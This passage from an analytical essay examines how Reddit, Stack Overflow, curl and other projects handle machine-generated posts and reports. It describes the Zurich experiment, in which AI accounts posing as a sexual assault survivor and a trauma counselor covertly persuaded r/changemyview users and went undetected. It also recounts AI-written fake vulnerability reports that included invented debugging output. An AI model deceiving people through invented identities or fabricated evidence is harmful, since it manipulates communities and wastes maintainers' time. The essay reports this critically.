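It would also look the same if questions and answers had fallen together, and questions were falling fast. After ChatGPT's release, the number of people posting at least three answers a week on Stack Overflow declined about four times as fast as before, and the number asking at least three questions declined about five times as fast. Starball attributed the drop in answers to the drop in questions, and reported going from about ten answers a day to three while spending just as much time looking. This explains most of the decline better than wrongful suspensions do, since suspending people for their answers can't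 account for a larger drop among people who ask. But it doesn't rule out that the site lost some good answerers unfairly, because with fewer questions to answer, those who remained could have covered for them.

The site has shrunk much further since then. According to Pang and colleagues, new questions fell 76 percent, from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024. They think AI sped up a decline that also had other causes. At 0.74 answers per question, surviving answers would have fallen from about 80,000 a month to 19,000. Reviewers now have much less to check, and people have less to gain from posting chatbot answers because there are fewer questions to answer and fewer readers to vote. If chatbot answers have become rare on Stack Overflow, the loss of people asking questions may have contributed more than the ban.

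## Reddit: volunteer moderators facing text they cannot identify

Stack Overflow has one rule on chatbot answers for the whole site, but Reddit lets each community, called a subreddit, write its own rules. Volunteer moderators enforce them, and they have to recognise machine-generated text before they can remove it. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than a thousand machine-written comments in a debating subreddit that bans them, and the moderators found out only when the researchers told them.

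### What puts an item in the queue

Reddit normally publishes posts and comments before moderators review them. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) describe three main routes into a subreddit's moderation queue. Readers can report a post or comment. AutoModerator, a program that moderators configure, can pick out anything that matches a pattern they set, such as a banned phrase. Reddit's sitewide spam filters also send items to the queue.

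AutoModerator and the site's filters can also hide an item until a moderator approves it. The queue therefore mixes reported comments that everyone can still read with filtered ones that only moderators can see. When moderators fall behind, bad comments stay up and some good ones stay hidden. Newcomers are especially likely to wait, because an optional feature called Crowd Control filters comments from people with very new accounts or little karma, Reddit's reputation score.

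Moderators see different information depending on which version of Reddit they use. The oldest version lists each item with its text, author, score and number of reports. On the newer website, moderators can open panels beside the queue that show the reasons for the reports, part of the surrounding discussion and the author's record in that community. The phone app shows cards that moderators swipe to approve or remove.

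Automated tools already make most removals on Reddit. The company has said that moderators removed more than 81 million posts and comments in one reporting period, and that AutoModerator and similar tools handled 68.6 percent of those removals. People removed the other 25 million or so by hand, and they also reviewed posts and comments that they decided to keep.

### How moderators work through it

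Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed 110 moderators in spring 2025, who together moderated 408 subreddits. All but four used the queue, and 56 said they worked straight through it at least some of the time. Some started with the newest items because those discussions were still going on, and others with the oldest because that seemed fairer. Moderators also disagreed about whether to start with readers' reports or filtered posts. One advised new moderators to put human reports first but personally started with a queue that mixed the two.

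Nearly three-quarters of respondents (74.5 percent) had handled the same item as another moderator. Most said this was rare, but it happened often in large communities with large teams, which have the least time to spare. One moderator complained that duplicated work wasted time when the team almost always had a backlog. Reddit shows when other moderators are active in the queue, but another respondent found the signs too subtle and unreliable to use.

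Moderators handle routine items quickly. One said the queue usually held fewer than 150 items and took under ten minutes to clear, or roughly four seconds each. Other items take much longer, and over 84 percent of respondents at least sometimes left the queue to look for more context. They read the rest of the thread, checked the author's history or asked a colleague. A moderator of a books subreddit searched the web to check whether a cover was real.

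Some moderators skip items they are unsure about and leave them for someone else, sometimes without a note. On Wikipedia's new pages patrol, the same habit probably makes the hardest articles wait longest. Suspected machine-generated text is likely to be among the skipped items, since it takes a long time to judge and a mistake can drive someone away. The survey can't confirm this, because it relied on what moderators said about themselves and didn't record how long items waited or which ones they skipped.

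### The signs moderators rely on

In *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025) interviewed 15 moderators of subreddits that restrict AI-generated content. Nine said AI-generated content fell below their community's standards, but the interviews took place in summer 2023, so complaints about clumsy prose and invented facts apply less to current models. Ten objected for social reasons that better models won't remove. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts, where people practise writing fiction, said that pasting in a chatbot's story defeats the purpose. A moderator of r/changemyview, the debating community that the Zurich team later used, saw no point in trying to change a view that was really ChatGPT's.

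Eight moderators had seen people use AI maliciously. One from r/news described accounts that built up karma with automated comments and then campaigned to sway opinion. Many communities admit only accounts with enough karma, and automated comments can help an account reach that threshold.

The moderators relied on several kinds of evidence:

- Twelve looked for typical wording or forms.
- Six checked the account, for example for a sudden change in writing style.
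- Four compared a post with the way their regulars write.
- Four used their knowledge of the subject. On r/museum, a 16th-century painter nobody had heard of would raise suspicion.

Some moderators also programmed these signs into AutoModerator. Six pasted posts into AI detectors, though they didn't fully trust the results. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts said one detector had flagged every poem.

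Most of the moderators interviewed were confident in their methods but had little opportunity to test them. They may never learn whether a comment they removed was machine-written, and they usually hear nothing more about the machine-written comments they leave up, so experience does little to correct either mistake. Seven moderators said there was less AI-generated content after they introduced rules against it, but they would have had the same impression if people had become better at hiding it.

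Three moderators said the work had increased. Moderators also took care to avoid false accusations. On r/explainlikeimfive they might watch an account for a while before banning it, and on r/changemyview they tried to talk to the author first.

Gilbert acknowledges that, despite this care, the AskHistorians team sometimes bans real people it has mistaken for bots. Members make mistakes too, and once accused a famous historian who had contributed there for years. The team removes all public accusations, so members have to raise their suspicions privately.

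### Rules against AI

In *AI Rules?* (2024), Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues counted how many subreddits had rules about AI. They collected the published rules of English-language communities in July 2023 and November 2024. Among communities in both collections, the share with such a rule more than doubled but reached only 1.2 percent. About two-thirds of the communities in the later collection published no rules of any kind. Among the largest 1 percent of communities, 17 percent had a rule about AI. These rules were most common in communities about art and celebrities, and they concerned images more often than text.

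The count misses communities that use a broader rule, such as one against plagiarism, to remove AI-generated posts. It also doesn't show how well moderators can enforce the rules or who else the rules keep out. In October 2026, r/opensource barred AI projects. *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the subreddit's new rules also stopped solo maintainers and people who don't speak English from sharing their work.

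### How much machine-generated text there is

In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran the detector Fast-DetectGPT on comments posted in 51 large subreddits from January 2022 to December 2024. It uses a small language model to compare the probability of a text with that of slightly altered versions. Machine-generated text tends to be more probable than its altered versions.

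To limit false positives, they counted a comment only if the detector put the probability that a machine had written it at 99 percent or more. They also left out comments of fewer than 250 tokens, or about 170 words, because detectors do worse on short texts. That left 9.0 million of the original 38.1 million comments. The highest monthly shares were:

| Type of community | Highest share in any month | Where and when |
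|---|---|---|
| Identity | 8.46% | r/teenagers, February 2023 |
| Social support and advice | 7.69% | r/malefashionadvice, July 2023 |
| Information seeking | 6.33% | r/askscience, July 2023 |
| Casual chat | 3.13% | r/funny, May 2023 |
| Discussion | 1.28% | r/politics, September 2023 |

These are peaks, and most communities had much less most of the time. Forums about suicide and mental health had very little. The totals depend heavily on the threshold, and lowering it from 99 to 95 percent doubled the estimate. The study also provides no evidence about short comments, which are most of what people post on Reddit.

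La Cava and colleagues' estimate probably includes some human writing, although they call it very conservative. In r/teenagers, the detector found machine-generated text even before ChatGPT's release. The researchers examined these comments, which were repetitive and lacked punctuation, and attributed them to older text generators. Teenagers repeatedly pasting the same line seem at least as likely a source, since repetitive text, like machine-generated text, is very predictable. If so, part of the 8.46 percent peak may also be human writing.

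The study also reports that 2 percent of active users produced all the machine-generated text, which mostly means that only about 2 percent had a comment above the detector's threshold. The detector marked between 10 and 40 percent of these users' comments, so most of their comments may have been their own writing. A moderator who bans such a user also loses those comments.

Readers' votes didn't push the marked comments down. La Cava and colleagues compared scores in 102 cases, each covering one subreddit in one month, with at least 50 comments of each kind. In 76 cases they found no consistent difference. In 25 of the other 26, the machine-generated comments scored higher. (The paper's own breakdown lists only 24 of the 26.)

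This is weak evidence that readers prefer machine-generated comments. Seven of the cases came from r/teenagers, where the detector may be unreliable, and some of those predate ChatGPT. The marked comments were also longer, averaging 339 words against 265 in the support and advice communities. The comparison didn't account for length, topic or the author's popularity. This part of the analysis also didn't account for timing, which matters because early comments on Reddit tend to collect more votes, as they do on Slashdot. Still, a moderator can't count on votes to bury machine-generated text.

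### The experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The forum had 3.8 million members in April 2025 and a rule against AI-generated comments.

The Zurich team wanted to know how persuasive a language model could be on r/changemyview. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, describes a four-month project, from November 2024 to March 2025, in which the team reviewed responses and then posted them from dozens of accounts. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than a thousand comments. The researchers said their accounts earned deltas and more than 10,000 points of comment karma.

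The moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers contacted them as "part of a disclosure step" (quoted in Ho, 2025), and then told the members. Some members may have suspected or reported individual comments earlier, but no report had led the moderators to discover the experiment.

Willison calls r/changemyview well moderated, and its members read arguments closely in order to answer them, so it should have had a better chance than most communities of detecting the Zurich accounts. But both of its moderators interviewed in 2023 rated their concern about AI as low, and one pointed out that trolls there were easy to spot. The Zurich accounts instead posted relevant arguments that many members liked and so had little reason to report.

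The experiment tests whether moderators can recognize AI-generated text, not whether they can keep up with a large volume of it. A thousand comments over four months is eight or nine a day, far too few to overload a large forum's queue. Because researchers checked the text first, the experiment also shows what a careful operator can do, not what happens when a program posts unchecked replies in bulk, which might leave more of the signs that moderators look for. But an operator who wanted to manipulate a discussion could take the same care, and the karma the accounts earned would help them get into other communities that require a minimum amount.

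The main ethical objection is that nobody in the forum had agreed to take part. The accounts also invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counselor, and people responded to them as if they were real. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking them. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval of the study and gave the principal investigator a warning. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and made formal legal demands. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, who were still recruiting for their survey when the news broke, stopped contacting moderators out of respect for the moderators'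 concerns about outside research.

### Rules Hub

In August 2026 Reddit announced Rules Hub, which lets moderators delegate some of their decisions to a language model. Horne (2026) explains in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* that Rules Hub judges whether a post or comment goes against the intent of a community's rule, whereas AutoModerator looks for words and patterns. An AutoModerator rule against insults needs a list of words, and it may catch someone who is quoting an insult or joking with a friend. A language model can take that context into account.

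Moderators still write the rules and choose which ones the model enforces. For each rule, they can have the model send suspected violations to the queue, hide them until someone checks them, or remove them without human review. They can test a rule on older posts before switching it on and read logs of the model's decisions afterwards.

Reddit tested Rules Hub for several months with moderators from more than 700 communities, then made it available to new subreddits and planned a wider release for later in 2026. The company said the tool wasn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities, which have some of the heaviest workloads. According to the design company ZURB, one moderator objected that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules.

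Reddit also wants communities to rely less on karma and account-age thresholds. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, it described them as invisible barriers to new users. The thresholds keep out genuine newcomers, but they also slow down people who open a new account to evade a ban. Lowering them is safe only if the model can tell these groups apart by what they post.

Community moderation may do well with insults and off-topic posts, where the evidence is in the text. A ban on machine-generated text is harder to enforce, because a civil and relevant comment may contain no evidence of who or what wrote it. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman suggest that platforms could show moderators how long someone spent editing a post, as Stack Overflow used saved drafts to estimate how many people were pasting in answers. This could help, but it would reduce users' privacy, and a patient person or a program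 could imitate slow typing.

### Meta's AI reviewers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has gone much further than Reddit in automating moderation. It uses paid reviewers rather than volunteers, and it has been cutting their jobs while giving more of their work to AI. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports the company's figures alongside complaints that employees made to the Guardian.

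Meta says that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes on average than human reviewers when acting on violations, and found 10 percent more violations. Employees call the change a "mess" and say the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts they shouldn't. Some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and employees say users now have a harder time getting wrong decisions corrected. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional and says people can appeal.

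Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose 80 percent of posts are in English and people make mistakes equally often in every language. If AI makes 30 percent fewer mistakes than people in English and 55 percent more in other languages, it still makes 13 percent fewer overall. The average would improve even though decisions got worse for the 20 percent of posts in other languages.

If the 13 percent reduction in mistakes refers to the error rate, total mistakes will still rise once the system makes about 15 percent more decisions than people did. Meta's figures also don't show how long a wrongly removed post stays down. If fewer people hear appeals, each mistake may do more harm, even if there are fewer mistakes overall.

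### What would show that delegation works

According to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), Reddit has promised not to change existing enforcement until it has tested and proven the replacements with moderators. Reddit tested Rules Hub in 700 communities, but that number doesn't measure the model's accuracy.

*LLM-Mod* (2024) tested an earlier language model on 744 posts from nine subreddits. The model correctly left alone 92.3 percent of posts that broke no rule but was bad at catching those that did. The first result means little by itself, because a program that approved everything would score 100 percent. Models have improved a great deal since then, but proof that they can moderate would still have to cover both kinds of mistake.

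To measure both, moderators could review a random sample of posts without seeing the model's decisions. The sample would have to be fairly large and include posts the model left alone, which would otherwise never reach the queue. If moderators check 300 of those posts and find no violations, they can be about 95 percent confident that the model is missing violations in fewer than 1 percent of the posts it leaves alone. They would need separate samples to learn whether it treats newcomers or non-native English speakers worse. Two moderators should judge each post independently, because the model can't be expected to agree with a team more often than its members agree with each other.

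Testing a rule on old posts is easier but less reliable, because moderators' past decisions include their mistakes. If r/changemyview had tested a model on its archive in March 2025, before its moderators knew about the Zurich experiment, the experiment's comments would have counted as legitimate. A model that correctly flagged them would have scored lower than one that missed them all.

A test on machine-generated text needs examples of known origin, such as the mix of chatbot text and pre-ChatGPT posts that Stack Overflow could have used. If moderators run the test in a private queue, no member will end up arguing with an invented person. Giving the same examples to the model and the moderators would show which does better.

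A trial should also record how many hours moderators work, including time spent on appeals, because a shorter queue may save them little time. Suppose a queue holds 140 items that take four seconds each and ten that take ten minutes each. If a model handles the 140 quick items perfectly, the queue shrinks by 93 percent, but the time moderators spend on it falls by only about 9 percent.

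## curl: a security inbox flooded first by false reports, then by true ones

Moderators decide most items in a Reddit queue in seconds, but three or four people can spend hours on one report to curl's security team. Curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over networks. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, estimates it has about 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Anyone can report a suspected vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. In 2025 more and more of these reports described flaws that didn't exist, and many of them were machine-generated. In 2026 the number of reports roughly doubled and most described real problems, which the team found harder to cope with.

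### From a report to a published vulnerability

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) explains how curl's security team handles a report. It arrives on HackerOne, a commercial platform for vulnerability reports, where only the reporter and the team's seven members can read it. On average, someone replies within an hour. Several members then examine the claim, which takes from a few hours to several days. They dismiss most reports fairly quickly and move those that describe ordinary bugs to the public bug tracker.

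A real vulnerability takes much more work. The team and the reporter agree on a severity (low, medium, high or critical) and write a patch. They find which versions have the flaw and which change introduced it, then explain all this in a public advisory. The flaw also gets a number in CVE, the catalogue that companies and security tools use to track known vulnerabilities. Curl can issue its own CVE numbers. It normally publishes the details with its next release, at most eight weeks away. It also publishes every closed report, including the invalid ones.

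Stenberg works on curl full time, usually about 50 hours a week, while other team members may have only three hours a week for it.

From April 2019, people who reported vulnerabilities could also earn rewards, ranging from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. By July 2025 the bounty program had paid more than $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities.

### How many reports were real

*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk in which Stenberg said that about one report in six described a real vulnerability before language models. By mid-July 2025, the share for that year had fallen to about 5 percent, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). At two reports a week, curl would have received about 54 reports by then, with only about three describing real vulnerabilities. The old rate would have produced about nine, so chance is an unlikely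 explanation.

About 20 percent of the 2025 reports were recognisably "AI slop", Stenberg's term for worthless machine-generated reports. Those alone can't explain the fall in the share of real reports, which would have been about 13 percent if one in six of the other reports had been real. The rest of the fall came from bad reports that the team couldn't identify as machine-generated, although it often suspected they were.

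A convincing fake report could take a lot of time to check. In May 2025 someone reported a flaw in curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol. The report included a demonstration and the output of a debugging session, but the function named in it wasn't in curl and the debugging session was fake. Stenberg admitted he had wasted far too much time on it.

In his talk at the start of February 2026, Stenberg said that about one in 20 or 30 reports was a confirmed vulnerability. That figure still circulates as if it were current, but *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that by late April the share was back to 15 or 16 percent and reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate.

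With twice as many reports and three times the share that are real, curl has about six times as many vulnerabilities to fix. The number of reports that aren't vulnerabilities also rose by nearly 80 percent, but many of those now describe ordinary bugs, which averaged about 43 percent of all reports in 2026 before November. Around four in ten reports were neither vulnerabilities nor bugs, presumably including the duplicates that Stenberg says have become common.

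### Declarations, bans and public shaming

The team first tried to change how reporters behaved. Open Source Security's interview *Curl vs AI* (May 2025) covers a new policy of banning offenders and setting rules for AI use. The team also changed the submission form to ask reporters whether they had used AI. Stenberg said in the talk that this worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. They had little reason to be honest, since admitting AI use invited suspicion and the team couldn't prove that anyone had lied.

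Bans failed, as they had at Digg, because a banned reporter could return with a new account the next day. HackerOne also lowers a reporter's reputation when a project closes a report as not applicable. This is a mild threat to people with an established record there, but it doesn't threaten new users unless a project refuses reports from people without a good record, as Node.js has done.

Stenberg also kept a public list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, which had 21 entries by mid-July 2025 and was still growing that November. Shaming people worked to some degree, but the reports kept coming. Such a list probably deters people who use their own names more than people with throwaway accounts.

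Another option was to charge a fee and refund it if the report was good. Stenberg thought this would slow people down significantly, but he considered it hostile for a project that wants to be open, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the money. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report and paying $20 for each real flaw, so reporters would need to be right more than half the time to make money. Even in the good years, only one report in six was confirmed as a vulnerability, so the average reporter would have lost money unless ordinary bugs counted too.

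### Ending the bounty

The rewards made it worthwhile to send reports even if nearly all of them were wrong. The average award was about $1,100, so if 5 percent of reports succeeded, each was worth about $55 on average to its sender. Somebody pasting in unchecked chatbot output had worse odds but spent only a few minutes. Stenberg thought the top prize explained why every report claimed a critical flaw.

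The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, called this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". The project said in its official notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems. Stenberg had expected some skilled professionals to leave once the money was gone, and wasn't sure the bad reports would stop, because many people who sent them sincerely believed they were helping.

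At the same time, the team moved its inbox from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts curl's code, and regretted it within weeks. Stenberg (2026) lists 15 complaints in *curl security moves again*. GitHub sent the full text of each confidential report by ordinary email, with no way to turn this off. The team couldn't publish invalid reports, label the machine-generated ones for its statistics or discuss a reporter privately inside the report. On 1 March it went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

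Email would have been worse because the team loses track of cases there. It can't easily support the reputation system Stenberg wanted, which would consider how a reporter has behaved toward other projects. The team also wanted a rate limit and a minimum account age.

### Did ending the bounty improve the reports?

Stenberg was at first unsure whether ending the bounty had helped. On 4 February 2026, early data suggested that it might not make much difference. In the weekly email of 12 February, Stenberg wrote that reports had become less frequent, but that slop had already turned up in the new GitHub inbox. By 25 February the flow had "dried out substantially", though Stenberg wondered whether people just hadn't found the new address yet. In the email of 13 March, Stenberg wrote that it was far too early for conclusions, that plenty of reports were still coming in and that slop might have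 dropped. In late April Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem, and dated the change to the return to HackerOne in March.

The bounty ended, the inbox moved twice and AI tools improved, all within about three months, so curl's own figures can't separate the effects of these changes. Rewards evidently weren't needed to start a flood, since someone at the talk from a project that had never paid them said it had seen a 600 percent increase in the same kind of bad report.

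Curl doesn't seem to have needed to stop paying for reports to get better ones. Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether others were seeing more reports of higher quality, and named 27 projects that said they were, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. Better models and tools could have improved the reports to all of these projects, but curl's decision to stop paying can't have improved those sent to Firefox.

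Stenberg himself calls the poll unscientific. Projects that had noticed the trend were more likely to answer, and the list doesn't show which of them paid rewards. Some may have lost their rewards at about the same time, because the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that had paid curl's reporters, paused payouts that spring.

Ending the bounty may still have helped. It could explain part of the quiet February, and the more capable tools of 2026 might have led to even more reports if curl had still offered rewards of $500 or more. It also did less harm than Stenberg had feared, because even if some people stopped reporting when the money stopped, others found more real vulnerabilities than before. But it didn't reduce the volume of reports for long, and their quality more likely recovered because the tools improved.

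### The load in hours

Stenberg's July 2025 post gives the best estimate of how much time a report takes. Three or four team members each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on a report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. The middle column below is based on 3.5 people spending an hour each.

| Reports arriving | Lowest estimate, hours a week | Middle estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
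| 2 a week (early 2025) | 3 | 7 | 24 |
| 1 a day (May 2026) | 10.5 | 24.5 | 84 |
| 10 a day (peak in October 2026) | 105 | 245 | 840 |

If Stenberg spent an entire 50-hour week on reports and the other six members gave three hours each, the team would have 68 hours. That is generous, because somebody also has to develop curl, though some of the six may give more than three hours. The team could manage even the highest workload estimate at two reports a week, and the middle estimate at one a day. At ten a day, even the lowest estimate is well above 68 hours.

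The October rate lasted about a week, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. The team can't have given each report as much attention as it did in 2025. Sixty-eight hours shared among 70 reports comes to 58 minutes of one person's time per report. Some reports have become quicker to check because a language model can now write the code that reproduces the problem, which used to be difficult for reporters. Duplicates may take less time too. But Stenberg complains that every report is now hundreds of lines long and often repetitive.

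These figures cover only the time spent deciding whether a report is right. If it is, the team still has to write the patch, the history and the advisory. At two reports a week with 5 percent confirmed, the team had to do this about once every ten weeks. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), from late May, describes twelve confirmed vulnerabilities, already a record for the project, waiting for a release still half a cycle away.

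Reports were then arriving at more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was spending almost every working day on them and wrote that a growing list of possible security problems takes a mental toll. His wife expressed concern about his hours for the first time. Curl has no parent company or foundation that could assign more people to the work, and most companies that use it don't pay for it.

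### A month with the inbox closed

In June the team announced that it would take no vulnerability reports in July. According to *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026), the HackerOne form would close on 1 July and reopen on 3 August, and the team would ignore reports sent by email. Customers with paid support contracts would get their usual service. The public trackers for bugs and code changes stayed open, and the team delayed the next release by two weeks to leave time for the backlog.

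In *What the bliss taught us*, published the day the form reopened, Stenberg called closing it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Within days the maintainers felt relieved and went back to reviewing new features and working on parts of the code they had neglected. Only one report came by email, and nobody answered it. The rules for organisations that issue CVE numbers require a response within 72 hours in some critical cases, but no such case arose.

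Stenberg thought the closure might lead worried companies to buy support contracts, but none did. The post concludes that commercial users weren't worried. Perhaps they weren't, but many may not have noticed the closure, and a large company could easily take longer than six weeks to approve a contract.

Stenberg didn't know whether the July pause in accepting reports did any harm, but said it would be a surprise if it had. The pause gave the team only temporary relief, because most of the flaws found in July were still there in August. Stenberg belongs to security teams at other projects that stayed open, and reports to those projects hardly slowed. Curl's release of 2 September fixed nine vulnerabilities in the main program and library, and the one six weeks later fixed 22. Some of those reports may have waited since July, but tools were also improving, and Stenberg hasn't published figures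 that would separate the two effects.

Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine, closed its inbox in 2023 and used the time to change how it worked. It normally received about 1,100 stories a month. *A Concerning Trend* (Clarke, 2023), by the magazine's editor, Neil Clarke, reports that by mid-February, 38 percent of that month's submissions had led to bans for plagiarised or machine-generated work. According to Quartz, Clarke banned more than 500 people that month. He closed the form on 20 February, after more than 50 submissions arrived before noon.

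Clarkesworld reopened in March with a program that sorted suspicious stories into a separate queue, which only Clarke can see. He reads every story in it, returns any that look wrongly sorted to the main queue, and bans an author only when certain. Honest authors whose stories are sorted there by mistake wait a few hours to a couple of weeks longer, and the magazine has published some of those stories. Clarke says this system has got the magazine through much worse surges than the one that shut it down.

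The program moved a substantial amount of work from the magazine's readers to Clarke without reducing the total. He accepts this in order to stay open to unknown writers. *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) reports about 130 more submissions a month than in the previous year, excluding work that led to a ban. Suspicious stories rose by about the same amount, so they account for essentially all of the growth.

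The computer scientist Donald Knuth has long paid small rewards to readers who report mistakes in books such as *The Art of Computer Programming*. In *Recent News*, under the heading "Help, I'm drowning!", Knuth (2026) announces a temporary moratorium on these reports, with no end date, because AI has led to more of them than one person can handle. Knuth doesn't complain that the reports are wrong, and elsewhere on the page thanks a reader who used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to help find a serious bug in one of Knuth's programs.

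### Reviewing in public

Curl changed its process again after the weekend in October when reports began arriving at ten a day. Since 26 October, the team has asked people to post suspected vulnerabilities of low or medium severity directly on the public bug tracker and to report only high and critical ones privately. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the team could quickly tell that over 90 percent of submissions in recent years were below high severity, so the change makes nearly the whole queue public.

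A maintainer labels each new public report as needing assessment, and later replaces that label with a severity or with a label meaning that it isn't a vulnerability. Anyone can comment in the meantime, dispute the verdict afterward or propose a fix. Stenberg admits that each report takes as much work as before and hopes that more people will share the work. They might, because whenever curl announces vulnerabilities, researchers run the fixes through AI models to look for similar mistakes, and an open process lets them do this before the release.

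It also lets attackers read about a flaw weeks before users can install a fixed version. Stenberg calls this unfortunate and unavoidable, so he limits the practice to less serious flaws. The added risk is smaller than it may seem, because the team already published its fixes for such flaws early, without saying why they mattered. Some people worried that reporters would mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and post it publicly, but Stenberg replied that reporters practically never understate what they have found.

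That month the team also limited each contributor to two open pull requests (proposed code changes), whether or not they use AI. The number of AI-assisted pull requests had risen steeply, and Stenberg suspected that some contributors didn't understand the changes their AI agents had written.

Under this kind of rate limit, a contributor can't send a third change until the team has dealt with one of the first two, so contributors have to slow down when reviewers do. A monthly cap on each submitter, which arXiv introduced the same month, doesn't adjust to the reviewers' pace. Even with the two-change limit, 100 contributors could still have 200 changes open, and it's too early to know how much the limit has helped.

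The team has also become stricter about what counts as a "low" severity vulnerability. AI tools try unusual combinations of curl's hundreds of options until something unexpected happens, often in a sequence that no real program would use. The team increasingly treats these cases as ordinary bugs. Curl's vulnerability disclosure policy also rules out small memory leaks, most crashes that a malicious server can cause, and low or medium flaws that affect only releases more than three years old. When a report is ruled out, the team doesn't have to write an advisory and companies don't have to react to one, but someone still has to assess the report and usually fix the bug.

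The curl team can't set its threshold for accepting security reports as high as it likes. It considered dismissing every low-severity report, but a reporter it turns down can appeal within the CVE system, and someone else may then issue a CVE number. Curl had its first such dispute in February 2026.

### Forty-five findings from one scan

In late October Max Dymond, one of the seven members of the security team, signed curl up for OSS-Scanner, a service from Anthropic that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. On 5 November an automated email announced 45 of them, one of medium severity and 44 low. It also listed 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg posted the 45 on the public tracker over several days so as not to swamp the team. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the verdicts:

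| The team's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 (91 percent) described a real problem that needed fixing, but only 11 percent were vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too often classified problems as vulnerabilities. Following the advice in the one completely wrong report would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

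The 11 percent isn't directly comparable with April's 15 or 16 percent, because the team had since raised its threshold for calling a bug a vulnerability. Some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as low-severity vulnerabilities in the spring.

The team sorted the findings into these groups in less than two weeks, but then had 41 problems to fix. A batch of 45 reports in 2025, when 5 percent were confirmed, would have contained about two vulnerabilities, and the team could have closed most of the others without further work. A few of the patches suggested in this batch were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the problems were still unfixed on 18 November.

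Most of these were theoretical problems that no user had ever reported. Handling them takes time away from bugs that users run into, and Stenberg wrote that it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

### Why the team can't ignore the reports

Stenberg says AI was involved to some extent in every one of the hundreds of reports from recent months. People who object to AI often tell him to ignore the slop, but refusing reports made with AI would mean refusing all of them. Wikipedia and Stack Overflow could save work by deleting text because AI wrote it. Clarke can reject a doubtful story without settling who wrote it, and the magazine loses little if he guesses wrong. But refusing a report because AI helped produce it would leave any real flaw in curl, and attackers can use the same tools to look for it.

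The best example is the flaw that made the team bring its October release forward by a few weeks. While curl was uploading a file, a malicious server could cut off the transfer in a way that left curl using memory it had already freed. The server could then fill that memory with its own data and, with a great deal of luck, run its own code on the user's machine. The team rated the flaw's severity as high, which it hadn't done for any flaw in three years. Luna Tong at Anthropic found it with OSS-Scanner, before the project had signed up for the service.

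The team has other reasons to read what it receives. Some members sell support for curl and have promised their customers secure releases, though no law requires the team to fix flaws. Members also care about the project's reputation, and Stenberg has written that the work is personal.

The July closure shows that the team can postpone reports for a month without any known harm. It was still risky, because nobody could know in advance what the unread reports would contain. If Tong had found the October flaw on 1 July, the team would not have accepted the report until 33 days later.

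## Node.js and GitHub: admitting only contributors with a record

Curl's team reads reports from anyone. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, mostly on servers, received a similar flood of security reports. In February 2026 it stopped accepting reports through HackerOne from people without a good record there. Some projects on GitHub have also begun to limit code changes from people they don't know. These limits respond to an old weakness of online reputation systems, that anyone can abandon a bad reputation and start again.

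### Why newcomers pay for other people's cheating

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a community whose members can change their names for free. In each round, members meet in random pairs, and each member either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see what each name has done, so members could punish a cheat in the next round if names were permanent, but a cheat who can change names comes back as a newcomer.

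| What a member does | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates twice under one name | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cheats and returns under a new name, and others trust newcomers | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cheats and returns, and others always cheat newcomers | 2 | −1 | 1 |
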